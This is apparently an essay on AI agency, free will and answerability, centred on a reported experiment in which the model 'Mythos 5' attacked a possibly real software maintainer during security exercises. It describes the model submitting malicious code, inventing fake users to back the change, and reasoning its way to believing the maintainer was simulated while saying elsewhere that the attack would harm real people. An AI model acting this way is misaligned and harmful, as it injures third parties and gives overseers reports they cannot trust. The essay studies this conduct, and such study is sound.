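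This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from an answerable agent. The facts that made the attack indefensible had no visible effect, while an instruction had a large one. The chimpanzee learned from the stone that its reason was bad. The instruction was more like the shepherd's whistle, which could have sent the dog either way. It is hard to explain the instruction's effect by saying that the model read the ban as evidence that somebody had thought about the case and found the attack wrong, because the model already had better evidence of that and could say so when asked.

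The other models did better but did not avoid the problem entirely. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 never did. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded, and it was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

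Mary is the most natural human parallel. She will say on Wednesday that smoking is bad for her, and smoke on Friday. But when she smokes at the party, she still believes she shouldn't, and that makes her feel guilty. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the model seems more like the woman who drives home thinking about dinner. If her friend has moved house and she turns into the old street out of habit, we say she forgot rather than that her will was weak.

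Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different diagnosis, "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task distorts the assessment of the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90 per cent of its answers, although many real projects contain such a file. In 21 per cent, it pointed out that the project suited the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of fakery, although the date was correct. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that would allow the attack, and less capable models from the same company used fewer of them. When the researchers put their question after each step, Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task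 went on.

This is good evidence of bias, but a motive is only one possible source. Security exercises are usually self-contained, and a model that starts from that assumption will interpret everything it finds as part of the exercise. Some of the 15 arguments have this form, such as the argument that no responsible designer would point players at a stranger. Once the record contains ten pages of such reasoning, the model may also just be continuing the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let models finish their tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how the companies trained the models.

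They also suggest that training on good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the answer "this would harm a real person" is a separate piece of behaviour with its own causes, rather than a judgement that the model then fails to act on. An employee who ticks "strongly agree" on a questionnaire about honesty and then pads his expenses may be a hypocrite, but he may also have learned to fill in questionnaires and expense claims separately and never connected the two. We would find out if his manager showed him both together. He could then blush, pay the money back or explain why a taxi at midnight was a fair expense.

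Nobody did this with Mythos 5. The clarifications appeared in a summary of its own earlier work, and nobody asked the attacking run to reconcile them with its plan. The experiment shows that information can change what a model writes without changing its actions. It does not show how the model would have responded to a supervisor who interrupted and argued. It also covers only security exercises and relies on written reasoning that may not reflect what the network was doing.

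### Free will, belief and playing a part

List takes the most generous position on what such systems could be. In his view, something has free will if it acts on goals and on something like beliefs, sometimes has more than one course of action open to it, and has intentions that make the difference to what it does. An intention makes the difference if the agent would not have acted without it, and would have acted with it in similar circumstances. We judge whether a machine meets these conditions by whether the best explanation of its behaviour implies that it does. A thermostat fails because a mechanical description explains it just as well (the comparison of agents with devices by Bayes' rule quantifies a similar judgement). A system may pass if it is too complex for anyone to explain in practice without mentioning its goals.

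The second condition looks hardest for a program to meet, because its state at each moment may fix what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe something. If we know only that Anna has to collect her son and cares about the vote, she might stay or go, even if the exact state of her brain leaves only one outcome. Likewise, a model that is trying to get a flag and can no longer use its email route might try several things next. A critic may say that these possibilities only reflect our ignorance of the details. List replies that economists and historians rely on the same kind of possibilities whenever they explain people's choices. This is a strong reply to anyone who grants free will to people but denies it to machines because machines run on algorithms.

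List's test is easier to attack where it depends on what we can explain in practice. Dennett's Martians could describe a language model without mentioning goals, as easily as we describe a thermostat. If having free will just meant being best explained as a chooser, the model would have free will relative to us but not to the Martians. List offers a realist version of his view, on which successfully explaining something as an agent is evidence of a real capacity but does not define it. In either version, he holds that moral responsibility also requires moral understanding. Answerability is not one of his three conditions for free will, so Mythos 5 could meet them all while attacking someone it would have described as real.

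Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we need to ascribe to it to predict it well. Emily Bender and colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which produce likely words without reference to meaning. Critics add that a model may contradict itself from one user to the next. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them without anyone intending it. Whether it has is largely an empirical question. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark have found parts of networks that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

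That is real support for belief about geography. It is harder to say what Mythos 5 believed about the maintainer. An interpreter could say that it believed the maintainer was simulated and would not have harmed a real person, or that it believed the maintainer was real but wanted the flag more than it wanted to avoid harm. Both accounts fit the attack, just as opposite goals fitted the walker's moves. The model's own answers do not decide between them, because those answers changed with the clarifications while its conduct stayed the same. In Davidson's method of interpretation, we look for the reading that makes the agent most consistent. Neither reading makes Mythos 5 very consistent, so an interpretationist should probably conclude that it had no definite belief about whether the maintainer was real.

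The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has defended another view, that a language model plays characters. He illustrates it with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts several questions and gives up. The chatbot says it was thinking of a violin. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may say a clarinet, which fits the earlier replies just as well. The network had never settled on an object. It was playing somebody thinking of one, and each new answer was another way of continuing the scene. On this view, Mythos 5 explained its attack as a hacker in a story about an exercise would, and answered the direct questions as a responsible assistant would. This explains the mismatch well, but it does not reduce the danger to the maintainer, because a model playing a hacker can still submit real code if it has internet access.

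Someone who doubts that any of this involves an agent can simply predict what the model will do and treat its reasons as more text to predict. The July incident partly supports this approach. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 runs, and that record is a much better guide to what it will do next than its opinion that attacking would be wrong. But the doubter will predict better if he refers to goals. Someone who knew only which commands the model had used so far would not expect it to submit a code change and then invent users to argue for the change.

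Chai and Railton offer the doubter a compromise by treating agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, assigning expected values to actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results that differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can swim towards light and dodge threats, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room. An agent built on a language model scores high on planning and lower on independence, because people still mostly set its final goals. Describing a model this way is more useful than asking whether it is an agent. Chai and Railton also say that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or emotion and only simulate qualities such as supportiveness. A further list of more sophisticated capacities includes communication,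 self-reflection and governing oneself by norms, all of which answerability requires.

### The network, the conversation and the character

It is still unclear which entity all these claims are about. List says that if an AI system has free will, that free will belongs to the whole system and not to the computer, just as Anna's belongs to her and not to her brain. This rules out the hardware but leaves at least three candidates.

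The first is the network, the fixed set of numbers that training produced. Anthropic releases it as Mythos 5, and the percentages in the table describe it. But it can serve thousands of conversations at once, with thousands of different aims, none of them its own. The second is the single conversation or run. The worst run in July had a plan, submitted the malicious code and invented the fake users, so it is the best candidate for whatever attacked the maintainer. The third is the character, the helpful assistant with opinions about harm, who appears in much the same form in every conversation. Stated preferences mostly describe this character.

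A person's words and actions are normally connected by one body and one memory. When Mary says on Wednesday that she will not smoke, and smokes on Friday, Ibrahim can complain to the person who promised. In the AISI experiment, the answer and the attack were two separate continuations of one summary. Neither came before the other, and both were equally what Mythos 5 did next. The run that attacked had never given its word, so it did not break it. A researcher could copy the answer into the record of the attacking run and see whether it restrained the model. If it did, the run would have begun to be answerable for something.

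Chai and Railton suggest treating artificial agents in law as we treat companies, which have no unified mind either. A company's spokesman can condemn bribery while its office abroad pays bribes, and a court can fine the company without deciding which of them expressed its true beliefs. The comparison shows that we can hold something to account without settling what it is like inside. This works for companies because people within them read the judgment, worry about the next fine and change how the office abroad behaves. For a language model, the people who do this are at Anthropic, and they do it by retraining the network. Chai and Railton compare such training to bringing up a child. It may come to involve reasons, but so far it looks more like what the shepherd does with his whistle.

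Suppose the maintainer wants to know why Mythos 5 chose that project. The run that chose it has ended, but Anthropic could load its record into the same network and ask. The reply would be as much a continuation of that run as the attack was. If Anthropic asked a hundred times, 60 replies might contain an apology and the other 40 an argument that the maintainer does not exist.
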